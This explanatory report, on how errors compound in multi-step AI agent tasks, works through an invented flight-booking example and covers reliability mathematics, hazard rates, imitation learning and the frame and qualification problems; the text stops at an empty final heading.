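# How small errors compound in multi-step AI agent tasks, and why the relevant context is hard to bound

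## Two ways a multi-step task can go wrong

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over several steps. While a language model on its own produces text, an agent can also send emails, edit files, run code or buy things. The definition in the OECD post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds that agents perceive their environment and act on it with some autonomy, using tools as needed. Anthropic's testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that mistakes can propagate and compound because later actions build on earlier ones.

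There are two common explanations for why agents fail at long tasks. The first is that errors compound, so an agent that is nearly always right at each step may still fail often when there are many steps. The second is a failure of judgement, in which an agent carries out every step properly but fails because it never considered a circumstance that mattered. The two problems call for different remedies, and a small errand can illustrate both.

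### A flight to San Francisco

Suppose that on Thursday 12 November 2026 a traveller in Pittsburgh types: "Book me a flight to San Francisco on Monday." (The traveller, the fares and the weather in what follows are invented.)

The agent first interprets the request. It turns "Monday" into 16 November and "San Francisco" into an airport code, assumes one adult, and takes Pittsburgh from the traveller's profile. It sends those values to a flight-search service, which returns forty flights. It compares them by price, departure time and number of stops, and chooses a $214 flight with a change of planes in Chicago over a $262 nonstop. Then it enters the traveller's details and the date into the airline's form, pays with a stored card, and confirms the booking by reading the reference number and reporting back.

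*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the loop behind this sequence. The model picks a tool (a program it can call, such as the search service or the payment form) and fills in the tool's inputs. The tool's output goes back to the model, which then calls another tool, asks the user a question, or gives its final answer. In real bookings, the agent usually stops a few times for the human. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) describes a run in which the agent searches, stops to collect the traveller's details, and asks before it buys.

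A *step* is one action or decision on which later ones may depend. The count above gives the errand seven steps (interpret, search, compare, choose, enter, pay, confirm), but counting every tool call might give twenty, and counting every click and typed field would give many more. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a framework for measuring how reliably agents do long tasks, counts the tool calls that a correct solution should need. It records separately how long the task would take a person, since the two can differ considerably. A statement such as "the agent fails after fifty steps" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as a step. The steps in the flight errand are also sequential in the sense used by *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, because each needs the result of the one before. If the agent misinterprets the request, it will search for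 the wrong thing, even if it searches well.

A *run* is one complete attempt at a task. Anthropic calls this a "trial", and *Beyond pass@1* calls it an "episode". Because a model's output varies, the same agent with the same request can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Success depends on the state of the world at the end of the run, not on the agent's closing message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing that the flight is booked, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

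*Per-step reliability*, written *p*, is the probability that the agent does a single step correctly. The term "reliability" comes from engineering. *Looking Forward* (2025) quotes the ISO 8402 standard, which defines it as the ability of an item to perform a required function, under given conditions and for a stated period. For an agent, the required function is hard to pin down. If the function of the choosing step is to pick the lowest fare, the agent may get it right 999 times in 1,000, and anyone can verify that from a list of prices. But if the agent has to pick the flight this traveller would want, nobody can estimate *p* without knowing a lot about the traveller.

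### The wrong date and the wrong flight

An *execution error* is a known step carried out wrongly, such as when the agent works out that Monday is the 16th but enters the 17th in the airline's form. Stoltz gives a similar example, a ticket to Lansing (LAN) instead of Los Angeles (LAX). Misreading a price or adding up a total incorrectly would also be execution errors.

Now suppose the agent enters the date, name and card correctly and books the lowest fare on the list. But forecasters expect a snowstorm in Chicago on Monday, and the traveller will probably miss the connection. Or there is no storm, but the traveller needs one more trip with the airline that flies the nonstop to keep a loyalty tier, and would gladly have paid the extra $48. Both are examples of what this report calls a *context error*, in which the agent carries out each step as intended but leaves out or misjudges a circumstance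 that matters.

In the storm case, the agent never looked at a forecast. *Defining AI Agents* calls this an exploration failure, meaning that the agent does not gather information critical to the task. In the loyalty case, the agent may have read the membership number in the traveller's profile but given it too little weight against the price. More searching would help with the storm, but not with the loyalty tier if the agent already had the information.

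Psychologists made much the same distinction for human error decades ago. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as the error that occurs when a person does something unintended. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, separated slips and lapses, where the action departs from the plan, from mistakes, where the action follows the plan but the plan is inadequate. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while a junior doctor who leaves a dose unadjusted because he doesn't realise that patients with kidney disease need a different one has made a mistake. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, the US Institute of Medicine adopted the same division, using the terms "error of execution" and "error of planning". A context error is narrower than an error of planning, because a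 plan can be bad even when no circumstance was overlooked, as when an agent tries to pay before it has picked a fare.

She and colleagues classify agent errors by where they enter an action. The agent may choose the wrong tool, as when a user asks it to request $30 from a friend and it sends the friend $30. It may choose the right tool but give it the wrong values, as with the date in the form. Or it may pick one of several possible readings of the request without asking, as when a user tells it to "handle" a payment request and it pays. Wrong tools and wrong values are mostly execution errors, and unjustified readings are mostly context errors.

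The two kinds of error can overlap. If the traveller had typed the request late on Sunday night, "Monday" could have meant the next day or eight days later, and an agent that booked the wrong one would have both misread a date and misjudged a circumstance. A rough test in such cases is to compare the record of the run with the request and the data the agent had. This comparison reveals the error in the form, where the 17th conflicts with the 16th in the agent's own notes, but not the problem with the flight through Chicago, which conflicts with nothing in the record.

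That test also explains why *recovery*, which means noticing and repairing an error before it spoils the result, is easier for execution errors. An agent that rereads the form before paying can find the 17th and change it. Automatic checks can also catch such errors. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* reports on a live purchase in which the customer approved a particular flight and fare, and the payment system could compare the transaction with that approval. If the details had differed, the payment would not have gone through. Such a check would block the payment if the date changed after approval, but it would not block the flight through Chicago, despite the storm, because the customer approved it. The customer's own review of the itinerary is a better safeguard against that error, provided they have heard about the weather.

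Checking can catch some context errors. An agent with a standing instruction to look up the forecast at every connection will find the storm. But the instruction's writer has to know beforehand what the agent should look up, and there are reasons to think that no list of relevant circumstances is ever complete. A real example arose the day before the invented request. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, United announced on 11 November 2026 that AI agents may not make bookings without its written permission, and that it will cancel such reservations without notice but honour those made earlier. Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* adds that travellers may still plan with AI tools, as long as a human makes the final booking. A checklist written in October would not have covered this ban. An agent could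 follow it without error and book a valid United ticket on Tuesday 10 November, then take the same steps on Thursday and leave its user with a ticket the airline says it will cancel.

Execution errors can be systematic, just as context errors can. Reason writes that human errors take recurrent and predictable forms, and that some situations are traps that produce the same error in one person after another. Agents could meet such traps as well. If an airline's calendar starts the week on Sunday and the agent treats the first column as Monday, it may pick the wrong day on every run. Repeating the task catches only slips that vary from run to run, so a recurring slip needs a different check, such as comparing the date on the ticket with the date in the request.

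### What the request leaves open

Suppose the traveller had been more careful and written, "Check the airline status before you book." This instruction is ambiguous, because "airline status" can mean the traveller's loyalty tier with a carrier or whether the carrier is operating normally that day, without strikes, outages or mass cancellations. An agent could follow the instruction by checking either the loyalty account or the operations page, and it may choose a different flight depending on which it checks.

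An *underspecified request* is an instruction that leaves open something on which the right outcome depends. She and her colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a query is underspecified when its wording and the available context together are not enough to determine the intended sequence of actions. They distinguish this from ambiguity, which is a property of the language itself. "Status" is an ambiguous word, but if the traveller wrote a minute earlier about being one trip short of gold, the agent can tell which meaning is intended, and the request is no longer underspecified on that point. A request can also be underspecified without being ambiguous. "On Monday" has a clear meaning, but for someone with a noon meeting in San Francisco, it leaves open the arrival time, which is the detail that matters.

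*AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents under incomplete instructions, sorts the gaps by whether they concern the goal, the context or a constraint. Each of these can be missing or ambiguous. In the flight errand, the agent might not know whether the traveller wants a return ticket (goal) or which of two stored traveller profiles applies (context). The traveller might also have forgotten to mention that their employer requires refundable tickets (constraint). The agent can finish the booking without knowing that rule, and the booking will appear successful until someone files the expenses.

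Every request leaves some details unspecified, and most of them don't matter. For example, the traveller did not say which browser the agent should use and does not care. The agent could ask about every missing detail, but answering thirty questions could take the traveller as much effort as booking the flight. So the agent has to judge which details matter, and it can make a context error in doing so.

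### Two claims, and what could test them

The compounding claim is that small error rates add up over many steps, so even an agent that is highly reliable at each step is unlikely to finish a long task. This claim is strongest if errors are independent, most of them make the run fail, and agents rarely recover. The ambiguity claim is that uncertainty about what matters makes some errors nearly unavoidable, however well the agent performs each step. This claim would be much weaker if agents stopped making such errors when they had ample information or could ask for it.

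Observing that agents fail more on longer tasks doesn't show which kind of failure is responsible, because a longer task has both more steps where a slip can occur and more places where an unmentioned circumstance can matter. An average success rate doesn't show this either. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that two agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same few tasks and the other fails at random. Suppose two agents each book 90 out of 100 flights correctly. The first occasionally slips on any sort of booking, while the second fails whenever a winter trip includes a connection. Trying again will often fix the first agent's failures but seldom the second's.

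Controlled experiments come closest to isolating execution errors. Researchers give a model a long chain of very simple steps and all the information it needs to do them, so that missing information cannot cause a failure, and record where errors begin. These experiments are artificial, since few real tasks come with all the relevant facts. Suites of tasks of varying length use more realistic work and show how success falls as tasks get longer, but long tasks also differ from short ones in other ways, so it is hard to tell what causes the decline.

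Running the same task several times addresses the problem that Rabanser and colleagues raise. If an agent succeeds in some runs and fails in others, the outcome depends partly on chance, and another attempt or a check may help. If it fails every time, the cause is stable: a trap, a missing skill, or a circumstance it always overlooks. Repetition alone will not show which. Rabanser and colleagues also change the conditions between runs, for example by rewording the instruction, making a tool time out or changing a date format, to find out whether success depended on details that should not matter.

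Tests with missing information address the ambiguity claim directly. Researchers remove or blur one piece of a complete task and compare the results. They have to know in advance which piece matters, so these tests can show how an agent copes with a gap somebody foresaw, but not with something like United's new rule. Most other tests avoid such gaps on purpose. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed, and that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. It cites tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the grading program looked in one particular place, so an agent could fail through no fault of its own. This is sound advice for building a fair test, but it also means that a high score on such a test is only weak evidence about context errors, because the designers have removed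 many of the chances to make them.

Reports from real use include circumstances that no designer thought of. Anthropic treats live monitoring and user research as complements to automated tests largely for this reason. But these reports rarely include how many runs went well, people are more likely to write up a spectacular failure than a dull one, and an outsider can rarely tell whether the agent made a mistake or never had the relevant fact.

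## The probability theory of chained steps

The calculation behind the compounding claim assumes that a task has *n* steps, that an agent does each one correctly with probability *p*, and that the run succeeds only if every step is correct. It also assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. The agent then gets through the first two steps with probability *p* × *p*, and through the whole task with probability *p^n*. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would complete the seven-step flight booking 93% of the time, a 50-step task 61% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

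The same formula gives the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p^n* equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*). If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69 steps.

| Per-step reliability | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
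|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 4 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

The rows of this table show that long chains fail even when each step is quite reliable, but the columns show that small gains in *p* allow much longer chains. When the error rate *e* = 1 − *p* is small, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 / *e*, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.5% increases the 50% length from 69 steps to 138, although tests of single steps would show only one fewer error in every 200.

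The formula also shows how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. Whatever the value of *p*, the 80% length is about a third of the 50% length, and the 99% length is about 1/69 of the 50% length. An agent that completes 690-step tasks half the time would reach 99% success only on tasks of about ten steps or fewer.

The *p* and *n* in the formula must use the same count of steps. If the flight booking succeeds 93% of the time and consists of seven steps, then *p* is 99%. If someone counts the same booking as twenty tool calls, each call has to be about 99.65% reliable to give the same 93%. Combining the 99% from the first count with the twenty steps from the second would wrongly give 82%.

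### From missiles to language models

Engineers used this calculation for machines long before anyone applied it to AI. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) recounts that the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed, even though their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The builders called in a mathematician, Robert Lusser, who derived what engineers now call Lusser's law. Under this law, a system's reliability is the product of its components' reliabilities, provided that the system works only when every component works and that the components fail independently.

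Carhart (1952) calculated in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works about 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components about 5% of the time. To keep the failure rate of a 50-component missile to 5%, engineers would need components that are 99.9% reliable on average. Engineers also had trouble finding out which components to improve. They established the cause of only six of the 36 failures in American test firings of captured V-2 rockets.

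Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, used the formula to argue against language models. *Objective-Driven AI*, notes on a talk he gave in July 2023, includes it. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the ones before. In slides from March 2024, LeCun (2024) defines *e* as the probability that any token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)^*n*, and he concludes that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

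Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that under this formula, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if the error rate *e* is 1% per token, and about every 700 if it is 0.1%. Models often write several coherent pages, so either *e* must be far smaller than these rates for such texts or the formula doesn't describe them.

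LeCun has acknowledged one of the weak points, the assumption that errors are independent. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slide for the seminar included the words "assuming independence of errors", which the March 2024 slide lacks. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun also called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

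His definition of *e* also depends on whether an answer with a corrected mistake counts as correct. Suppose a model writes a wrong sum and corrects it two lines later. If the set of correct answers includes this one, the wrong sum never took the output outside that set, and *e* counts only the errors that the model will not correct, which could be much rarer than visible slips. If the set excludes it, the formula may be right about flawless text, but most users care more about whether the final answer is correct. A participant in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes a related objection, that text can drift away from a model's training data without becoming incoherent or untrue.

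Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the argument's best-known comparison at a Google Cloud event in 2025, when he likened compounding errors to compound interest. Two reports, apparently of the same remarks, give different numbers. In Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*, he describes a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps, after which the chance of a correct answer is random. In ITPro's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says AI isn’t a ‘silver bullet’*, he speaks of 50 to 100 steps and a result that is "potentially 50/50". The ITPro numbers fit the formula, which gives 61% at 50 steps and 37% at 100. At 5,000 steps, the formula gives about one chance in 10^22, far below 50%. Hassabis was also talking about world models, the internal simulations a system uses for planning, so his 1% was a prediction error, not a measured failure rate for agents'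 actions.

Companies that sell tools for testing or repairing agents have quoted per-step error rates of 1% and 20%. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. The testing company Patronus AI lists among its press coverage a VentureBeat article with a headline that agents fail 63% of the time on complex tasks. A 1% error rate over 100 steps gives the same figure (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%). The match doesn't prove that the headline came from the formula, but the number shouldn't be treated as a finding without knowing which agents failed at which tasks. The result also depends heavily on the assumed rate, since an agent would complete a ten-step task 90% of the time at a 1% error rate but only 11% of the time at 20%.

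### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula *p^n* depends on four assumptions: all steps are equally reliable, errors are independent, the agent never recovers from an error, and the task needs every step. Each can fail, and the size of the effect varies greatly.

If a task requires all 100 of its steps to be right, an agent with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 37% of the time. If the task can still succeed with any one step wrong, the success rate rises to 74%, and with up to two wrong, to 92%. For example, an agent comparing forty flights may misread the price of one that the traveller would never have chosen, without affecting the booking.

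Engineers create this kind of slack by adding spare parts. In Carhart's example, a guidance system works 75% of the time. If a missile carries two and either can do the job, it loses guidance only when both fail. That happens one time in sixteen, so reliability rises to 94%. Carhart notes that the device that switches between them must be reliable. The calculation is also correct only if the two systems fail independently. If a shared design fault causes every failure, the second system doesn't improve reliability. An agent that asks a copy of itself to check its work may face the same problem.

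Recovery has a larger effect. Suppose an agent makes an error at 1% of steps but immediately notices and repairs 90% of its errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave lasting damage, and the agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Success still declines in the same way as tasks get longer, but it now takes 1,000 steps to fall to 37%, so the agent can handle tasks ten times longer at the same success rate.

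Miranda suggests a model in which the agent is either on track or off it, and can get back on track at any step. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 1% chance of leaving it at each step, and one that is off track has a 9% chance of returning. Its chance of ending on track settles at 90%, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. The two models give almost the same answer at 100 steps but very different ones at 1,000, because only Miranda's lets the agent correct an error it missed at first. Real tasks mix the two, since an agent can correct an email while it is a draft but cannot unsend it. Miranda proposes testing which curve better fits AI models that work with a verifier, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, but reports no results.

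Both models assume that the agent can notice the error. Suppose that 1% of steps contain execution errors and another 0.2% contain context errors that no check will find. If the agent repairs 90% of the execution errors, it completes 100 steps 74% of the time. Repairing 99% of them raises this only to 81%, and repairing all of them to 82%. These rates are invented, but they show how a small number of undetected context errors can cause most of the remaining failures once checking has removed most of the execution errors.

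Errors can be more clustered or more evenly spread than independence predicts. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong on average, but the errors come in bursts of five, as when an agent misreads one table and copies five wrong entries from it. A burst then starts about once in 500 steps, and roughly 82% of 100-step runs contain no errors. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more runs error-free but puts more errors in the rest.

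This also means that we can't find the success rate of whole runs by counting wrong steps and putting the average into *p^n*. That rate depends on the chance of an error at each step when every earlier step was correct.

When the average reliability of a task's steps is fixed, differences between the steps have little effect on the task's chance of success if there are many weak steps, and a larger effect if there are few. A task with 100 steps that are each 99% reliable succeeds 37% of the time. If ninety steps are perfect and ten are 90% reliable, the average is still 99%, and the task succeeds 35% of the time. If 98 are perfect and two are 50% reliable, it succeeds 25% of the time. The effect is much larger when some tasks are harder than others at every step, as is usually the case in a test suite.

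Suppose an agent's per-step reliability is 0.999 on half its tasks and 0.95 on the other half. At 50 steps, it completes 95% of the easier tasks and 8% of the harder ones, or 51% overall. An analyst who saw only the 51% and assumed a constant per-step reliability would expect 26% at 100 steps, since 0.51 × 0.51 is 0.26. The actual figure is 46%, because the agent still completes 90% of the easier tasks, even though it fails nearly all the harder ones.

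### Hazard rates and the Lindy effect

The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing at the next moment or step, given no failure so far. Under *p^n*, the hazard rate is 1 − *p* at every step, so an agent that has survived 90 steps is as likely to fail at the next step as it was at the first. In continuous time, a constant hazard rate *k* gives a probability of e^(−*kt*) of surviving to time *t*, as in radioactive decay. Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the error rate.

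A hazard rate can also rise, for example if an agent's input fills up with old messages and tool outputs that make each new step harder. If the error rate grows by 0.02 percentage points at every step, it averages about 1% over the first 100 steps. The chance of success is then 77% at 50 steps, 36% at 100 and under 2% at 200. A constant 1% error rate would give 61%, 37% and 13%, so the two agents would score almost the same on a test that used only 100-step tasks.

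Falling hazard rates are harder to interpret. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, studies the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more, as with books that stay in print. People often explain this by a falling hazard rate, meaning that each book becomes less likely to go out of print as it ages. Ord shows that the tendency also arises when every item has a constant hazard rate, provided the rates differ between items and the observer doesn't know which item has which. In a process he calls winnowing, items with high rates fail early, so the survivors are increasingly those that were robust from the start.

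The mixed test suite above works in the same way. At the first step, half the runs face a 0.1% risk and half a 5% risk, so the average hazard rate is 2.6%. After 50 steps, harder tasks make up about 7% of the surviving runs, and the average has dropped to 0.5%. After 100 steps it is 0.13%. An observer who pooled the runs might conclude that the agent improves during a run, perhaps because it learns the task, although its reliability on each task stayed the same. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) cites proofs that the pooled rate falls in any mixture of two constant failure rates.

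Ord also works out the case where constant hazard rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The pooled survival curve eventually falls in proportion to 1 / *t*, much more slowly than any exponential. A run that has lasted 100 steps then has about an even chance of lasting another 100, and a run that has lasted 1,000 has about the same chance of lasting another 1,000. This pattern continues only if some rates are arbitrarily close to zero. In the mixed suite, the lowest rate is 0.1%, so once the runs on harder tasks have failed, the curve becomes exponential and halves every 693 steps.

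Winnowing can even make an agent seem to grow more reliable as tasks go on when it is becoming less reliable during every one. Ord finds that the pooled curve can show a Lindy effect when each item's own hazard rate rises as a power of time, as long as the items differ enough in the size of that rate. This matters for the data on real agents. Ord first fitted a constant hazard rate to those data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), then concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably falls. To separate winnowing from real improvement, researchers would need to run the same tasks many times and compare the hazard rates task by task.

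### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

An error at one step can put the agent in a situation that its training did not prepare it for, where further errors are more likely. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's behaviour, studied this problem before language-model agents existed.

A program can learn to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. A good driver keeps the car near the middle of the road, so the recordings mostly show it there, and the program copies the driver well in those positions. If the program steers slightly wrong and ends up near the edge, it is more likely to steer wrong again, because it has seen few examples of that position and none of how to get back.

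*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a limit on how much errors can compound when a learner imitates an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates this result and builds on it. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters, and let *T* be the number of steps. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the learner's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. The limit grows with the square of *T* because the learner might go wrong at any of *T* steps, and an early mistake can spoil up to *T* steps after it.

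With ε at 1% and *T* at 100, independent errors would produce one mistake per run on average. The bound is 100 mistakes, the same as getting every step wrong, so it is uninformative at this length. But the growth it describes can happen. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner trains with the correct previous item as input but, in use, receives its own previous output. By their formula for the expected number of mistakes, a 1% training error leads to about half a mistake over 10 steps and about 29 over 100, which is more than fifty times as many mistakes in a sequence ten times as long.

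These results measure something different from *p^n*. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same situations as the expert, so its chance of a flawless run is still roughly (1 − ε)^*T*. After a mistake, unfamiliar states make recovery less likely and the damage greater. This matters a lot if the agent could otherwise have repaired the error, or if each further wrong action does more harm, but it matters little if a single error ruins the task.

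Ross and colleagues also show when the extra cost grows only linearly with the number of steps. Suppose the learner has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, and any one mistake would add at most *u* to the total cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. Then the extra cost is at most *uT*ε. With *u* at 5, an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this bound is 5, while the quadratic bound is 100. *u* stays small when the expert could recover within a few steps, but if a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again. In the flight errand, a wrong date costs almost nothing to fix before payment but may cost the whole fare afterwards.

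Their training method, DAgger, aims at the first of these conditions. The learner acts, the expert labels the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the examples so far. After several rounds, the examples include the edge of the road as well as the middle. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger outperformed earlier approaches on a racing game and a Super Mario game.

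A language model trained only to predict human text has a problem similar to the copying driver's: it trains on other people's words but then has to continue from its own. Training on the model's own attempts can reduce this mismatch, but it requires a signal for what went wrong. In DAgger, that signal comes from an expert who already knows the right action. If the expert also overlooks the snowstorm in Chicago, the model will learn to overlook it too.

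### Do errors gather at a few key decisions?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that tokens are not all alike. Most are easy to predict from the surrounding text, and the model gets them right almost every time. A small share, which they call key tokens, carry facts, logical connections or changes of topic, and the correctness of the whole depends on these. In place of (1 − *e*)^*n* they propose

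(1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_non)^(*n* − *k*),

where *k* is the number of key tokens, *e*_key is their error rate, and *e*_non is the error rate of the rest, which they expect to approach zero as context accumulates. Reliability then depends mainly on *k*, and a text can grow much longer without becoming much less reliable if *k* grows slowly.

The argument depends on that last condition. Suppose a 100-token answer contains ten key tokens, each with a 10% error rate, and the other tokens are always right. The answer is correct 35% of the time, slightly less than if all 100 tokens had a 1% error rate, so concentrating the errors doesn't help at this length. The accuracy of a 10,000-token answer depends on how many key tokens it contains.

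| How the number of key tokens grows | Key tokens in 10,000 | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 1,000 | practically zero |
| With the square root of length | 100 | 0.003% |
| With the logarithm of length | 20 | 12% |
| Not at all beyond ten | 10 | 35% |

The evidence that Arbuzov and colleagues cite for key tokens is mostly about their share of the text, which they describe as small and stable, at roughly 5% to 10%. But if the share is stable, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length. This is the case in the top row of the table, and it gives the same exponential decline as LeCun's formula. Their argument holds only if the share shrinks as texts get longer, which they offer as a hypothesis. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together on a single benchmark, and that they have not fitted their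 predicted curves to data.

Their main measure of a key token is also an imperfect guide to importance. It picks out tokens that are much easier to predict with distant context than without it. A digit in a departure date might qualify, but so might a character's name in a story, where a mistake would matter less. A token can also be decisive without depending on anything far back in the text.

Some tasks, such as applying the same simple operation to every item in a long list, have no small set of key decisions because every item counts equally. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accuracy on such tasks falls sharply, typically between 10 and 300 items, although the models can take in far longer texts. Independent errors would produce a smooth exponential decline, so the study proposes that errors at different positions influence one another.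 Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, instead propose that small inaccuracies build up inside the model until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their two-parameter formula matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of repetitive tasks, with some deviations. These findings count against both sides of the dispute, since neither uniform independent errors nor a handful of key decisions would produce such a sharp drop on these lists.

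The reply is more plausible for work like the flight errand, where typing a name correctly is routine but choosing the flight is not. A longer errand, however, such as arranging travel for a whole conference, involves more choices as well as more typing. Even with few key decisions, a majority vote over several attempts removes only the errors that vary between attempts, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure to predict which errors will vary.

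## Why no list of relevant circumstances is complete

The formulas for chained steps assume that somebody knows which steps a task needs and what counts as doing each one correctly. An agent booking a flight has no list of these. Its designers could try to write one, with entries for the weather, loyalty schemes and employers' travel rules. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists have tried something similar in their own fields, and each group found that the list stays incomplete however long it gets.

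### What an action changes

The oldest version of the difficulty is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described and named in 1969, when researchers wanted machines to reason about actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose a machine paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. A machine that reasons only from the two rules can conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

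The obvious fix is to add rules, called frame axioms, that state what each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N rules. A booking program with 50 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 10,000, most of them trivial, such as "entering a name does not change the fare". Researchers instead wanted a single default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a rule because it does not let a new fact cancel an earlier conclusion, so researchers developed non-monotonic logics, which do. The encyclopedia calls this narrow, technical problem "more-or-less solved".

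A wider problem is how a machine finds the consequences that matter among all those that don't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with three imaginary robots. Each must rescue its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but didn't work out that the bomb would come along. The second, R1D1, is built to deduce the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and has started on another useless proof, when the bomb explodes. The third, R2D1, can label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, labelling thousands of irrelevant ones, when its bomb explodes.

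R1 made a context error. It carried out its plan as intended but missed a circumstance that mattered. R2D1 shows why a relevance test alone doesn't prevent such errors. If the robot has to examine every item to decide whether to ignore it, ignoring things saves no time. Dennett concludes that a system must ignore most of what it knows without first examining all of it.

Better knowledge wouldn't solve this either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It would know that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997 and that the room almost certainly contains no live elephants, but it would still have to find the one fact that matters. Similarly, a booking agent could have access to an accurate snow forecast for Chicago and never connect it with the itinerary.

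### What an action depends on

McCarthy also described a related difficulty, the qualification problem, in listing the conditions that must hold for an action to succeed. His example, in *Circumscription* (1980), is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. More conditions can be added until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. Similarly, a plane ticket gets the traveller to San Francisco provided the plane flies, the connection holds and the name on the ticket matches the traveller's identity card. Since United's announcement of 11 November, it also matters whether the airline accepts bookings made by AI agents.

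McCarthy makes the point with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He imagines a solver who proposes walking to a bridge and, when told there isn't one, suggests a helicopter. When shown the correct solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's wording doesn't rule out any of these possibilities, and no reasonable amount of extra wording could rule out every possibility like them.

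Circumscription is McCarthy's proposal for how a machine could reason past such objections. The machine assumes that the only things that can prevent the boat's use are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If nothing in those facts implies that the oars are missing, it concludes that the boat will work, and it withdraws the conclusion if it later learns of a leak. McCarthy notes that the conclusion is correct only if the machine took all the relevant facts into account. This holds in a puzzle because solvers agree that nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or common sense implies. There is no such agreement about a real river, so he would treat the same conclusion there as a hypothesis. Circumscription states precisely what an agent assumes when it books an ordinary-looking flight, but doesn't guarantee that the assumption is true.

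### Relevance depends on everything else

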